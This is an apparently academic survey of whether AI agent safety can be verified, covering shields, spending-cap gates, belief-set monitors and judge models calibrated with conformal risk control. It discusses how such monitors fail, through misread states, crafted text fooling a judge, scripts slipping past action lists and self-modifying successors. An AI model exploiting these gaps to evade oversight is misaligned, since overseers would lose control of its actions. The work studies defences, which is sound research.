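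Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to Storm, a program that analyses such models, and report certified results for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Each run had a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared two kinds of algorithm:

- One calculated with exact fractions. All its certificates were valid, and producing them usually took at most twice as long as solving the problem without a certificate.
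- The other used ordinary rounded arithmetic. Rounding often pushed a number slightly past its bound, and the checker rejected the certificate. Always rounding in the safe direction and making smaller updates prevented many of these errors, but producing a certificate typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long as an ordinary run.

Generating a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually timed out for models with more than ten million. The formally verified checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to about a million. It spent much of that time reading the files. The checks also exposed bugs in the new code during development. But the proof of correctness does not cover the code that builds the model from its description or the code that reads the files, so a bug there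 could still produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

### Shields for rules about numbers

A shield can also handle infinitely many inputs and actions if its rules depend on only finitely many facts about them. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give an example in which the environment supplies an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y. There are two rules:

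- If x is below 10, the agent's next answer must be above 9.
- If x is at least 10, the agent's current answer must be at most x.

These rules depend only on whether x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method replaces each comparison with a yes-or-no variable, and an arithmetic solver works out which combinations the agent can achieve for each kind of input. The resulting game is finite, so the fixed-point iteration always stops. When the agent proposes an unsafe number at runtime, the solver finds a safe one, and can be set to choose the one closest to the agent's proposal.

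For example, suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers obey both rules. The fifth must be above 9, because the previous input was 5, and at most 10, because the current input is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10.

The method requires an algorithm that can decide statements of the form "there are some values such that, for all other values, …" in the chosen arithmetic. Linear arithmetic on the integers and polynomial arithmetic on the real numbers both have such an algorithm. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the shielded agent then obeys the rules whatever actions it proposes.

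Sometimes no shield exists because the environment can force a violation. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short explanation of how it can do so. In one example, the environment chooses x and the agent chooses an integer y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x. The environment can play 1 and then 2, so the agent needs an integer strictly between 1 and 2, and there is none. If y could be any real number, the agent could always answer 1.5, and a shield would exist.

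This explanation is *unconditional*, because the same two moves work whatever the agent does. In a *conditional* explanation, the environment's moves depend on the agent's earlier answers. Conditional explanations can be shorter but are harder to find. In tests on two versions of each of eight industrial specifications, searching up to 100 steps for an unconditional explanation took 8 to 14 seconds, plus 3 to 7 seconds to convert the rules into yes-or-no form. Applying an arithmetic solver directly took about as long in total. A conditional search of 10 steps took 6 to 90 minutes, and half the searches of 20 steps did not finish.

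The explanations can show an engineer which assumption to change. In one example, a drone has to avoid obstacles in the wind, but no shield can guarantee that it will. An unconditional explanation shows wind so strong that the drone crashes whatever it does. A conditional one shows the drone recovering from one gust before a stronger gust blows it the opposite way. This second explanation shows that the model unrealistically lets the wind reverse from one step to the next. The engineer can rule out such reversals and try again, but the new shield's guarantee will apply only if real wind behaves as assumed.

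If no shield exists for a safety rule of this kind, a long enough conditional search will always find an explanation. This is because the rules can depend on whether a comparison was true at an earlier step, but not on the values compared at that step. They therefore cannot require the next value of n to be one less than the current value, so the falling counter cannot arise.

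## Which restrictions make safety decidable, and at what cost?

The undecidability proofs all build a program that runs an arbitrary computation for as long as it takes and then acts on the result. Safety may become decidable if an engineer rules out such programs by limiting a program's memory, running time, language or form. Restricting the language in which people write rules addresses a different question, whether any sequence of actions could break a given rule.

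| Restriction | What an algorithm can then decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model with m bits of memory | Whether the program ever breaks the rule | Up to 2^m states to search, and a result that holds only for the model |
| Time limit of T steps | Whether the program breaks the rule within T steps | About T steps of checking in the worst case, and no information about later steps |
| Programs that always halt, with inputs of L bits | Whether every output obeys the rule | Up to 2^L inputs to check, and no open-ended tasks |
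| Approved list of program forms | Whether the program is on the list | Rejection of safe programs that are not on the list |
| Restricted rule language | Whether any sequence of actions could break the rule | No rules about refunds or comparisons between totals, and no information about what the agent will do |

### A finite model

A program with m bits of memory, including its current position in the code, has at most 2^m states. If it takes no input, running it for 2^m steps shows whether it ever breaks the rule, just as 55 steps did for a fixed cart policy.

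Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, a problem known as *state explosion*. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that one megabit of memory gives 2^1,000,000 states and recommend designs with a limit closer to 2^80. Checking 2^80 states at a billion per second would still take 38 million years.

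A checker can verify a program that has m bits of memory and takes no input with roughly twice that memory, using m bits to simulate the program and another m to count its steps up to 2^m. Melo and colleagues also say that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one, which overstates the memory needed. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs at least m bits itself, minus a constant. With less, a program with m bits could run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

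Time is the greater obstacle, because searching the states one by one can take 2^m steps. A method that always finishes in polynomial time exists if and only if P equals PSPACE. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

Limiting the length of a program instead of its memory does not make safety decidable. Only finitely many programs have at most k bits, so a table of correct verdicts exists for each k. But Pérez-Acle points out that no algorithm can produce the table for every k. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any program is safe by producing the table for its length and looking up the verdict.

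Engineers usually avoid state explosion by choosing a sound abstraction with few states, such as the cart's distance and speed.

### A time limit

An algorithm can decide whether a program breaks a rule in its first T steps by running it for T steps. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, similarly caps the computation in each transaction with a *gas limit*.

A step limit makes safety decidable only if it applies to the program as well as to the test. If the program must stop after T steps, a clean test of that length proves that it never breaks the safety rule on that input. If the program can keep running after the test ends, it may break the rule at step T + 1. A program limited to T steps cannot do any task that takes longer.

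One might hope that a clever checker could read the program and reach a verdict much faster than by running it. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program. Let D be a checker that always determines correctly whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps. We can write a program d that does the following:

1. It runs D on the text of d, with the limit T.
2. If D's verdict is "safe", it performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stops.

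Suppose D is fast enough for d to complete both steps within the limit. If the verdict is "safe", d performs the forbidden operation in time, so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "unsafe", d never performs the operation, so the verdict is wrong again. Since D is always right, it must be too slow for d to complete both steps within the limit. On a standard model of a computer, running D inside d is slower than running D directly by at most a constant factor. D therefore needs at least T/c steps on this program, for some constant c and all large enough T.

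The program d is short because its length depends on the number of digits in T, not on T itself. A limit of a trillion steps takes only 40 bits to write down, but with that limit an always-correct checker may have to do roughly a trillion steps of work.

In the worst case, checking a program in advance is at most a constant factor faster than running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. A checker that is faster on every program has to abstain or make mistakes on some of them. Pérez-Acle notes that it is still unknown whether every correct verdict could come with a short proof that is quick to check.

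Pérez-Acle built this adversary for eight checkers and tested each at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit, T, was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One of them ran the program for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024, it returned "safe" after 513 steps, and the program performed the forbidden operation at step 515. Others searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, judged programs by their length or flipped a coin.

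These programs are unusual, and the theorem does not apply to average running time. In the random sample described earlier, fairly short tests caught nearly every unsafe program. The theorem also does not prove that a program with m bits of memory takes 2^m steps to check, because d needs enough memory to run the checker. That question depends on how P relates to PSPACE.

### A language that always halts

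A standard feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. Melo and colleagues argue that this makes its safety decidable. They assume a *judge function*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, an engineer can run the network on all 2^L of them and apply the judge function to each input and its output.

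Checking every input takes 65,536 runs for 16-bit inputs but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300-bit inputs, which are shorter than a line of text. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network is linear and checking each region instead. They also propose a method that needs less computation and no checking in advance. The judge examines each output at runtime, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback output that the judge accepts. This gate works for any program that always halts, provided that the judge also halts and accepts at least one output for every input. The fallback may be useless, and Melo and colleagues expect that defining the judge will be the hardest part.

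The number of possible inputs must also be finite, which the paper's title leaves out. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For any machine M and input w, consider a program that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide whether any given program of this kind always returns 0.

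A single call to a language model halts because the software stops it after a fixed number of tokens (pieces of text), but an agent calls the model in a loop until the task is finished, which may never happen. Melo and colleagues propose counting the steps of the whole run and forcing the agent into a final state once it reaches a fixed limit. This makes safety decidable again, but the number of cases to check grows with the length of the run. If the agent receives 16 new bits of input at each of 20 steps, there are 2^320 possible sequences of inputs.

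The paper also suggests penalising the agent for time, so that its score is R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that eventually exceeds any reward. This works only if the agent maximises that score, which a trained network may not do, a problem the paper discusses as inner alignment. A counter outside the network is a stronger safeguard because it stops the run whatever the network outputs.

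A language in which every program halts also excludes some useful behaviour, such as watching a server indefinitely. The language cannot even express every program that halts. Suppose an algorithm can list all the programs in the language that take a number and return a number. Consider the program that takes n, runs the nth program on the list on input n, and adds one to the result. This program always halts, but for every n it differs from the nth program on input n, so it is not on the list.

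As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A network that always halts may still give a harmful answer every time.

### An approved list of program forms

A gatekeeper may not need to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes between the programs it must admit, O, and the programs it may admit, P. Here P contains all the programs that obey the rule. The gatekeeper needs a set A that contains everything it must admit and nothing forbidden:

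O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that must answer yes or no for every program can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A satisfies this condition. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never answer for some programs, a confirmable set is enough. This is because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and, given such a set, a gatekeeper can meet both requirements by testing whether each program is in it.

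For instance, suppose the gatekeeper must admit every program that loads a number and then returns it. Each has two instructions, and a checker can recognise it from its text. The gatekeeper can admit these programs and reject all others, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe.

Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to several existing systems:

- **Kernel-extension verifiers.** The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, or kernel, through a system called eBPF. A verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so the approved list consists of the programs that its methods can handle. Some safe programs fail the check.
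- **Gas limits.** A gas limit replaces the original rule with one about the first T steps. Every program that obeys the new rule can then be on the list, but deciding which ones do takes about T steps in the worst case.
- **Proof-carrying code.** Each program arrives with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. The programs that have a valid proof form a confirmable set, which leaves out infinitely many safe programs. The programmer, or the agent that wrote the program, has to find the proof.

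No approved list can work if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, because A would then have to equal P. Making some requests optional does not necessarily help. Suppose each request is marked "required" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program marked "required". We could still use a suitable list to confirm the safety of any safe program by marking it "required" and submitting it.

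The list also needs a membership test, which is an algorithm that decides whether a given program is on the list. An assistant may be able to generate programs of a certain kind endlessly even if no such test exists for them. Requiring a form that a checker can recognise from the program's text avoids this problem.

To measure how much a crude list leaves out, Pérez-Acle classified every deterministic model with three, four or five states. Models this small can be classified exactly, so any omissions came from the lists.

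| Rule | Models on the list | Share of compliant models on the list, three states | Share on the list, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Those that do not contain the operation | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Publish the same values whichever secret the program receives | Those that publish nothing | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Always answer eventually | Those without loops | 100% | 100% |

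The first two lists never admitted a forbidden model, but they excluded more compliant ones as the models grew. For instance, a list excludes a model that contains the forbidden operation even if the model never reaches that operation.

Methods that give a verdict only when they have conclusive evidence can do better. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language. On the forbidden-operation rule, these methods settled 98.2% of the programs. On the confidentiality rule, they settled 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known. They made no mistakes on either rule. Programs this short are far easier to judge than the code an agent writes for a real task.

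### A restricted rule language

Before deploying a rule, an engineer may want to know whether any sequence of actions could break it. A rule that nothing can break never blocks anything, usually because of a mistake in how it was written. For example, a rule may tell the gate to block a transfer if the total is both above 100 and below 50. Ray studies when an algorithm can find such mistakes in rules that use counters.

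If a rule may use two counters that can rise, fall and be compared with zero, no algorithm can always determine whether some sequence of actions breaks it. Minsky showed that a program with two such counters can perform any computation. Ray turns any such program into a rule about an action called "tick". Each tick executes one instruction of the program in the rule's memory, and the tick that makes the program halt breaks the rule. Some sequence of actions can therefore break the rule if and only if the program halts. A second action switches the rule off for good, so an agent can always obey it.

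A gate can still enforce this rule by carrying out one instruction at each tick and blocking the tick if the program would halt. No algorithm can determine whether the gate will ever block a tick.

Ray also describes a language in which an algorithm can always determine whether a rule can be broken. It has four main restrictions:

- Counters can only rise.
- A rule can compare a counter, or a counter plus the amount of the proposed action, with a fixed number but not with another counter.
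- If a rule keeps separate records for each recipient, an action can read and change only the record of the recipient it names.
- Separate rules cannot read each other's memory.

The second restriction is necessary because two counters that only increase can simulate one that can also decrease. If one counter records deposits and another records withdrawals, their difference is a balance that can go up and down, and testing whether the counters are equal is the same as testing whether the balance is zero.

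Suppose a gate caps an agent's total transfers to any one recipient at 100 dollars, and all transfers are in whole dollars. The agent proposes transfers of 60, 30, 20 and 10 dollars to the same person. The gate allows the first two, which total 90 dollars. It blocks the third, which would bring the total to 110, and allows the fourth, which brings it to 100.

There are infinitely many possible totals and recipients, but two simplifications let an algorithm check whether anyone could break this rule. First, the algorithm can stop counting at 101. Totals never fall, so once a total exceeds 100, its exact value no longer matters. The algorithm can also treat every transfer above 100 as 101, which leaves 102 possible totals, from 0 to 101. Second, it can check just one recipient. The records do not affect each other, so if a sequence of transfers takes someone over the cap, the transfers to that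 person would exceed it on their own. The algorithm quickly finds that a single transfer of 101 breaks the rule, so the cap does restrict the agent.

For a daily cap, the gate keeps a separate total for each recipient on each date. Because it starts new totals each day, it never has to reset one to zero. This requires a trusted clock to attach the right date to each transfer.

Ray proves that the analysis is in PSPACE for the whole language, which can also express limits on the number of calls, authentication before access, and bans on sending anything after the user has revoked permission. The analysis can still take exponentially long. A cap of a million takes only 20 bits to write but allows about a million possible totals, and using several counters multiplies the number of cases. Enforcement takes much less computation because the gate only has to look up and update one recipient's record.

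Some reasonable rules don't fit this language. A cap on spending after refunds needs a total that can fall, and "never pay contractors more than employees" compares two totals. A daily cap fits, but it lets the agent transfer 100 dollars just before midnight and another 100 just after. The engineer can still use rules outside the language, but there is no longer a guarantee that an algorithm can analyse them.

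### A finite monitor and an unpredictable agent

The analysis of the spending cap covers every possible sequence of transfers, but it does not show which ones the agent will make. Similarly, the monitor for "send no messages after reading a file" has only two states, and an algorithm can always compute its verdict on a proposed action, but this does not make an arbitrary agent's future actions predictable.

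Suppose an agent reads a file, searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and sends a message if it finds one. The gate will block the message if the agent tries to send it, but nobody knows whether the agent will ever try. However small the monitor is, it and the agent together form a finite system only if the agent's memory is limited, as it is for a cart with a fixed policy.

A short list of allowed actions can also make an agent seem more restricted than it is. An agent may be limited to reading files, writing files and running scripts, but a script may send messages, delete backups or transfer money. The list therefore restricts the agent only if the script's actions also pass through the gate, as they do in Tether.

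*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds this requirement into a programming language. As in *The Two Boundaries*, programs can compute freely but can only request actions. Each request, called an *intent*, is a finite record of the action, its target, its parameters and its context. The system that runs the program logs its decision on every intent and can hold an intent until someone outside the program approves it.

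The rules have to be checks that always finish and use only finite, recorded information. McCann acknowledges that such checks are trivially decidable. The difficult part is designing the language so that an agent can act only through them. One program can call another, but the called program's permissions cannot exceed the caller's, so an agent gains nothing by moving a forbidden action into a script.

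McCann used the proof assistant Rocq to verify that, in the formal model, every action first passes a check and every decision is logged. More than 70,000 random tests found no disagreement between the implementation and the specification. The guarantee covers only programs in this language. Ordinary Python programs can open network connections and start other programs directly, so developers would have to rewrite them or run them inside a separate enforcement layer. If the rules allow an intent that starts an ordinary Python process with full network access, the original problem returns.

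### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the costs of these restrictions reflect a general trade-off. According to the paper, no verifier for a general AI system can have all three of these properties:

- *soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system;
- *completeness*: it certifies every safe system;
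- *tractability*: it finishes in polynomial time.

An exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe in one fixed, finite environment, but the problem is PSPACE-hard for some rules. Whether the system is safe in every finite environment, of any size, is undecidable by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, we can write a logical sentence that describes a run of M, from start to halt, as a finite grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could decide which sentences hold in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

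Gumbau Mezquita uses the second part to argue against Melo and colleagues. Limiting a system to a finite machine that always halts makes that particular machine checkable, but a system that modifies itself may become any of infinitely many finite machines.

If P and PSPACE differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. In a single fixed environment, a verifier can be sound and complete, but it may not be tractable. "Trade-off" is a poor description of the limit across all finite environments, because no verifier can be both sound and complete there, even with unlimited time.

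The paper also overstates how slow verification must be. It claims that if P and PSPACE differ, some rules have no verification procedure that takes less than exponential time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. It doesn't rule out one that takes n^(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than an exponential. Pérez-Acle's theorem about time limits is a firmer basis for the same concern because it needs no unproved assumption. It shows that no always-correct checker can finish in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T.

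Engineers also seldom need a verifier that covers every finite environment. If they know the maximum size of the hardware, they have only finitely many environments to check, although there may be far too many to check in practice. A proof about one system can also cover every size, as the formula for the cart's kernel does for tracks of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem only rules out a general method that finds such a proof whenever the system is safe.

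Methods used in practice mostly give up completeness or restrict the system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses several. An agent that must prove each action safe cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. An agent that plans only k steps ahead is easier to analyse but misses later consequences, and one with no access to networks or machinery can do little beyond answering questions. Gumbau Mezquita also counts shields as a sacrifice of this kind, which is true when the shield's model is too coarse but not when the shield is maximally permissive.

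Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, and shows that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether a modification leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty in the proof is finding out whether the original program is safe, which the conclusion assumes is known. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm can decide its safety correctly by always answering "no".

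A similar conclusion does hold if a safe program can install any program as its successor, because deciding whether the successor is safe is then as hard as deciding it for arbitrary programs. But a gate can block a new version until it comes with a valid proof of safety, and keep the old version running in the meantime. The system starts with a proven version and can move only to another proven version, so the set of proven versions is an invariant. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that a series of separate certificates never adds up to a guarantee that safety will last. The system may have to reject or postpone useful improvements, and the proof must also show that no version can change the gate or the rule it enforces.

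## What if the monitor misreads the situation?

A gate can check every action correctly and still allow a crash if it has the wrong information about the current state. Suppose the cart is at d = 5 with speed 3, but its sensor reads d = 6. The shield lets the cart hold its speed because that action is permitted at d = 6 and speed 3. The cart then moves to d = 2 at speed 3, where no action can prevent a crash.

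The shield's log would contain nothing unusual. At d = 2 the sensor reads 3, which is inside the kernel at speed 3, so the shield brakes, as its list of allowed actions requires. At d = 0 the sensor reads 1, which is inside the kernel at speed 2, and the shield brakes again, but the cart then goes through the wall.

If the sensor always reads one unit too high, the engineer can recover the true distance by subtracting one. An error that comes and goes is harder to handle. Suppose the sensor is sometimes right and sometimes one unit too high. A reading of 6 then means that the true distance is 5 or 6. Holding the speed is safe at 6 but not at 5, so the shield has to assume the distance is 5 and brake.

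The repair makes the shield stricter. The shield allows 105 combinations of reading, speed and action with an exact sensor, but can allow only 93 with the unreliable one. It now brakes at a reading of 6 even when the cart really is at 6. The number of first readings from which it can guarantee safety falls from 45 to 42. For example, it can no longer guarantee safety from a first reading of 3 at speed 3, because the cart may be at d = 2.

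Remembering earlier readings restores some of this freedom. After the shield brakes at a reading of 6 and speed 3, the cart must be at d = 3 or d = 4 with speed 2. Suppose the next reading is 3. By itself, this reading would mean a distance of 2 or 3, and the shield would have to brake again. But the two readings together leave only d = 3, where the cart can safely hold its speed.

### One action for every possible state

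A *belief set* contains every state the system could be in, given all the readings and actions so far. After each action and reading, the gate updates the set in two steps:

1. It replaces each state in the set with all the states that the action could lead to.
2. It discards the states that do not fit the new reading.

The gate must then find one action that is safe for every state left in the set. This is easy for the cart, because braking is safe everywhere in the kernel. In other systems, two states may each be safe but require different actions, as with the robot that had to choose a corridor without knowing which door would close.

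The fixed-point calculation still works, but on collections of belief sets instead of sets of states. For a collection C, the safety operation becomes

F(C) = { B ⊆ K : there is an action after which every possible reading gives an updated set in C }.

We can find every belief set from which the gate can guarantee safety by starting with all non-empty subsets of K and applying F until nothing changes. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) prove in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that the gate can win the original game exactly when it can win the game on belief sets. Their proof extends John Reif's construction for safety rules. A policy without memory is enough for safety when the gate has full information, but the gate may need memory when there are hidden states. Choosing actions at random does not help with a safety rule.

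A model with N states has up to 2^N − 1 belief sets, and Zhong and Zhu construct models in which all of them occur. For the cart's 55 permitted states, the upper limit is about 36 quadrillion. The cart has only 105 belief sets because each sensor reading narrows the distance to at most two neighbouring values.

An algorithm can also save work by storing only the largest safe belief sets, as Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues do, because every non-empty subset of a safe set is safe under the same actions. The cart has only one largest safe set, the kernel, which represents 35 trillion smaller ones.

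*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) combines a shield with a program that tracks the possible states in this way. The engineer has to supply every possible transition, but not the probabilities or the rewards.

These guarantees assume that the sensor's error stays within its stated bound. If some assumption of the model fails at step t with probability at most εₜ, whatever has happened before, then Zhong and Zhu show that the probability of a violation within H steps is at most

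ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_(H−1).

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. If the probability of failure is 0.001 per step, the bound is 10% for 100 steps but reaches 100% at 1,000 steps, where it guarantees nothing. The engineer also needs a separate justification for each εₜ, because a low failure rate in one experiment does not establish a bound.

### Which hidden-state problems can an algorithm solve?

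If the gate must rule out every possible violation, the problem is decidable for any finite model, because there are only finitely many belief sets. If some risk is acceptable, the problem is harder because the gate must account for how likely each state is, and there are infinitely many possible probability distributions. The standard model for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which actions have random outcomes and the agent receives only an observation of each state.

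| Question about a finite model with hidden states | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can some controller rule out a violation forever? | Yes, but it may take exponential time |
| Does a given finite controller stay safe forever with probability above α? | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Can some controller stay safe for n steps with probability above α? | Yes |
| Can some controller stay safe forever with probability above α? | No, but an algorithm can confirm every "yes" |
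| Can some controller ensure, with probability 1, that an event eventually stops recurring? | No in general, yes for controllers with finite memory |

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, explain why "yes" answers to the fourth question can be confirmed. They prove that if any controller stays safe forever with probability above α, then one with finite memory does too. With probability one, a run that stays safe forever eventually reaches a belief from which a finite-memory controller can guarantee safety. A finite-memory controller can therefore copy the original until it has reached such beliefs with high enough probability, then switch to a controller that guarantees safety. An algorithm can confirm a "yes" by checking every finite-memory controller in turn, but it may search forever if none is good enough.

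In one of their examples, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The robot must have a probability above 0.7 of staying on the grid and avoiding certain cells. Their program first proposed always moving right, but a model checker found that this takes the robot off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The program then proposed moving right three times and going up and down between two safe cells of different colours. This plan needs only four memory states and succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

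Despite undecidability, an engineer can compute the best possible safety probability to any accuracy, given enough time. No controller is more likely to stay safe forever than to stay safe for n steps, so the best n-step probability is an upper bound, and it falls towards the true optimum as n grows. Better and better finite controllers give lower bounds that rise towards the same value. Comparing the optimum with α runs forever only when the two are exactly equal.

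Reaching a goal is harder to analyze than staying safe. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) reports an earlier result about agents that receive no information while they act. No algorithm can always determine whether some sequence of actions succeeds with probability at least 99% or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 1%, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that, for many ways of measuring risk, comparing the best long-run reward with a threshold is also undecidable, even when every state looks the same to the agent.

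*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) traces such results to information loss that accumulates without limit. The paper studies systems whose exact state almost surely becomes known again and again, for example because the system occasionally resets in a way the agent can see. For large classes of these systems, an algorithm can decide whether a controller can meet a goal with probability 1 by tracking only which states are possible, not how likely each one is. The state can still take very long to become known, at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps in one of the paper's models with n + 2 states.

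### What an agent's history and proposals reveal

A model that leaves out a language-model agent's conversation can have an empty safe set. A two-currency version of Zhong and Zhu's constructed case shows why.

Suppose an agent makes payments from an account that is in either euros or dollars, and every payment must be in the account's currency. The agent always proposes payments in the currency named in the user's instructions, and the gate can only pass these proposals on. If the gate's model includes the instructions, two combinations are safe forever: a euro account with euro instructions, and a dollar account with dollar instructions.

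Without the instructions, the model must include both dollar and euro proposals at each account. The gate has no safe response to a proposal whose currency doesn't match the account's, so neither account is safe and the safe set is empty. This happens only because the gate can't block a payment without consequences. If it could, both accounts would be safe whether or not the model included the instructions.

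A proposal can also give the gate information it lacks. Suppose the gate now has to set the currency of each payment itself but cannot see which account is open. Neither currency is safe for both accounts. But if the agent can see the account, and proposes a payment in euros only when a euro account is open, the proposal reveals which currency to use.

Zhong and Zhu prove that a gate without memory can keep the system inside a given set exactly when, for every combination of reading and proposal, a single response is safe in all the states that remain possible. Checking the states in pairs is not enough, because if three states have the safe responses {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every pair shares a response but no response is safe in all three.

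Using proposals as evidence weakens the guarantee by making it depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves. The cart's shield works for any policy, but the payment gate fails if the agent, through error or manipulation, proposes euros when a dollar account is open. Such assumptions can easily be wrong. In tests where a language model proposed updates to records, 22 of 450 episodes contained a proposal outside the range the researchers' model allowed.

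In the other 428 episodes, the full gate completed and verified every task without a violation. The researchers then removed one resource at a time:

- **Information about which server held the authoritative records.** There were still no violations, but the agent completed no tasks, because waiting was the only response that was safe in every possible case.
- **Permission to use some of the routes.** The agent completed 410 tasks.
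- **Confirmation that an update had taken effect.** The agent again completed 410 tasks, but the gate could not certify that any of them was complete.

### Rules that need a judge

Some rules depend on facts that no sensor can measure. Ray gives the example of an assistant that must never email private data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains private data requires interpretation. Engineers usually use another model, the *judge*, to score each proposed action, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold.

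A *miss* is a violation that the gate allows, and a *false block* is a harmless action that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For any given miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, identifies the rule with the fewest false blocks, and no combination of judges can do better with the same information. The rule divides the probability of seeing that information if the action were a violation by the probability of seeing it if the action were harmless, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios.

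Telling a monitor where a request came from can make it much more accurate. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, in which a trusted user had requested one call and untrusted tool output had requested the other. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance. When judges were also given the source of the request, one based on a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

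Even a small miss rate adds up over a long task, as it did for the monitor that missed 1% of actions. To limit this risk, an engineer can calibrate the threshold with a method called *conformal risk control*. Suppose the chance of a violation during a task of H steps must be at most δ. The engineer

1. collects n examples of violations and has the judge score them;
2. counts, for each possible threshold, the number m of examples that the gate would miss;
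3. chooses the highest threshold for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is at most δ/H.

Ray proves that the risk is then at most δ, however good the judge is. A bad judge or too few examples will make the threshold so low that the gate blocks nearly everything. For δ = 5% and a task of H = 20 steps, the target for each step is δ/H = 0.25%, so the engineer needs at least 399 violations even if the judge misses none. Calibrating on whole episodes removes the division by H and lowers the minimum to 19 episodes, but the episodes must then be representative from start to finish.

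Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which counted as violations. With a target miss rate of δ = 5% for a single step, the calibrated gate blocked everything with every judge. The sample was too small for that target, because each calibration used only about half the violations, and with n = 18 the bound on the miss rate is 1/19, or 5.3%, even for a perfect judge. With δ = 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With δ = 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm that it met the target.

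The bound requires the calibration examples and the violations that occur in use to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. This may no longer hold when the agent is updated or starts serving different users. The bound is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher risk. Crafted text can also mislead a judge, and calibration on ordinary examples does not protect against this.

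### When blocking changes what the agent does next

An engineer might record an agent without a gate, have a judge score the recorded actions, and calculate how well a gate would have worked. Ray proves that this method can fail even with unlimited recordings.

Suppose two agents each take two actions, and the first is a violation 10% of the time. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless, so recordings of the two agents without a gate look the same. They differ only after a block, when one agent proposes something harmless and the other proposes a violation half the time.

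Suppose the judge gives every action the same score and the gate must never miss a violation. The gate has to block the first action of both agents, which is a false block 90% of the time. It can allow the first agent's second action but must block the other agent's, which adds a false block half the time. The minimum is therefore 0.9 false blocks per task for the first agent and 1.4 for the other, and the engineer cannot tell from recordings made without a gate which agent they have. Ray's reruns with a live gate confirmed that blocking changes what real agents do.

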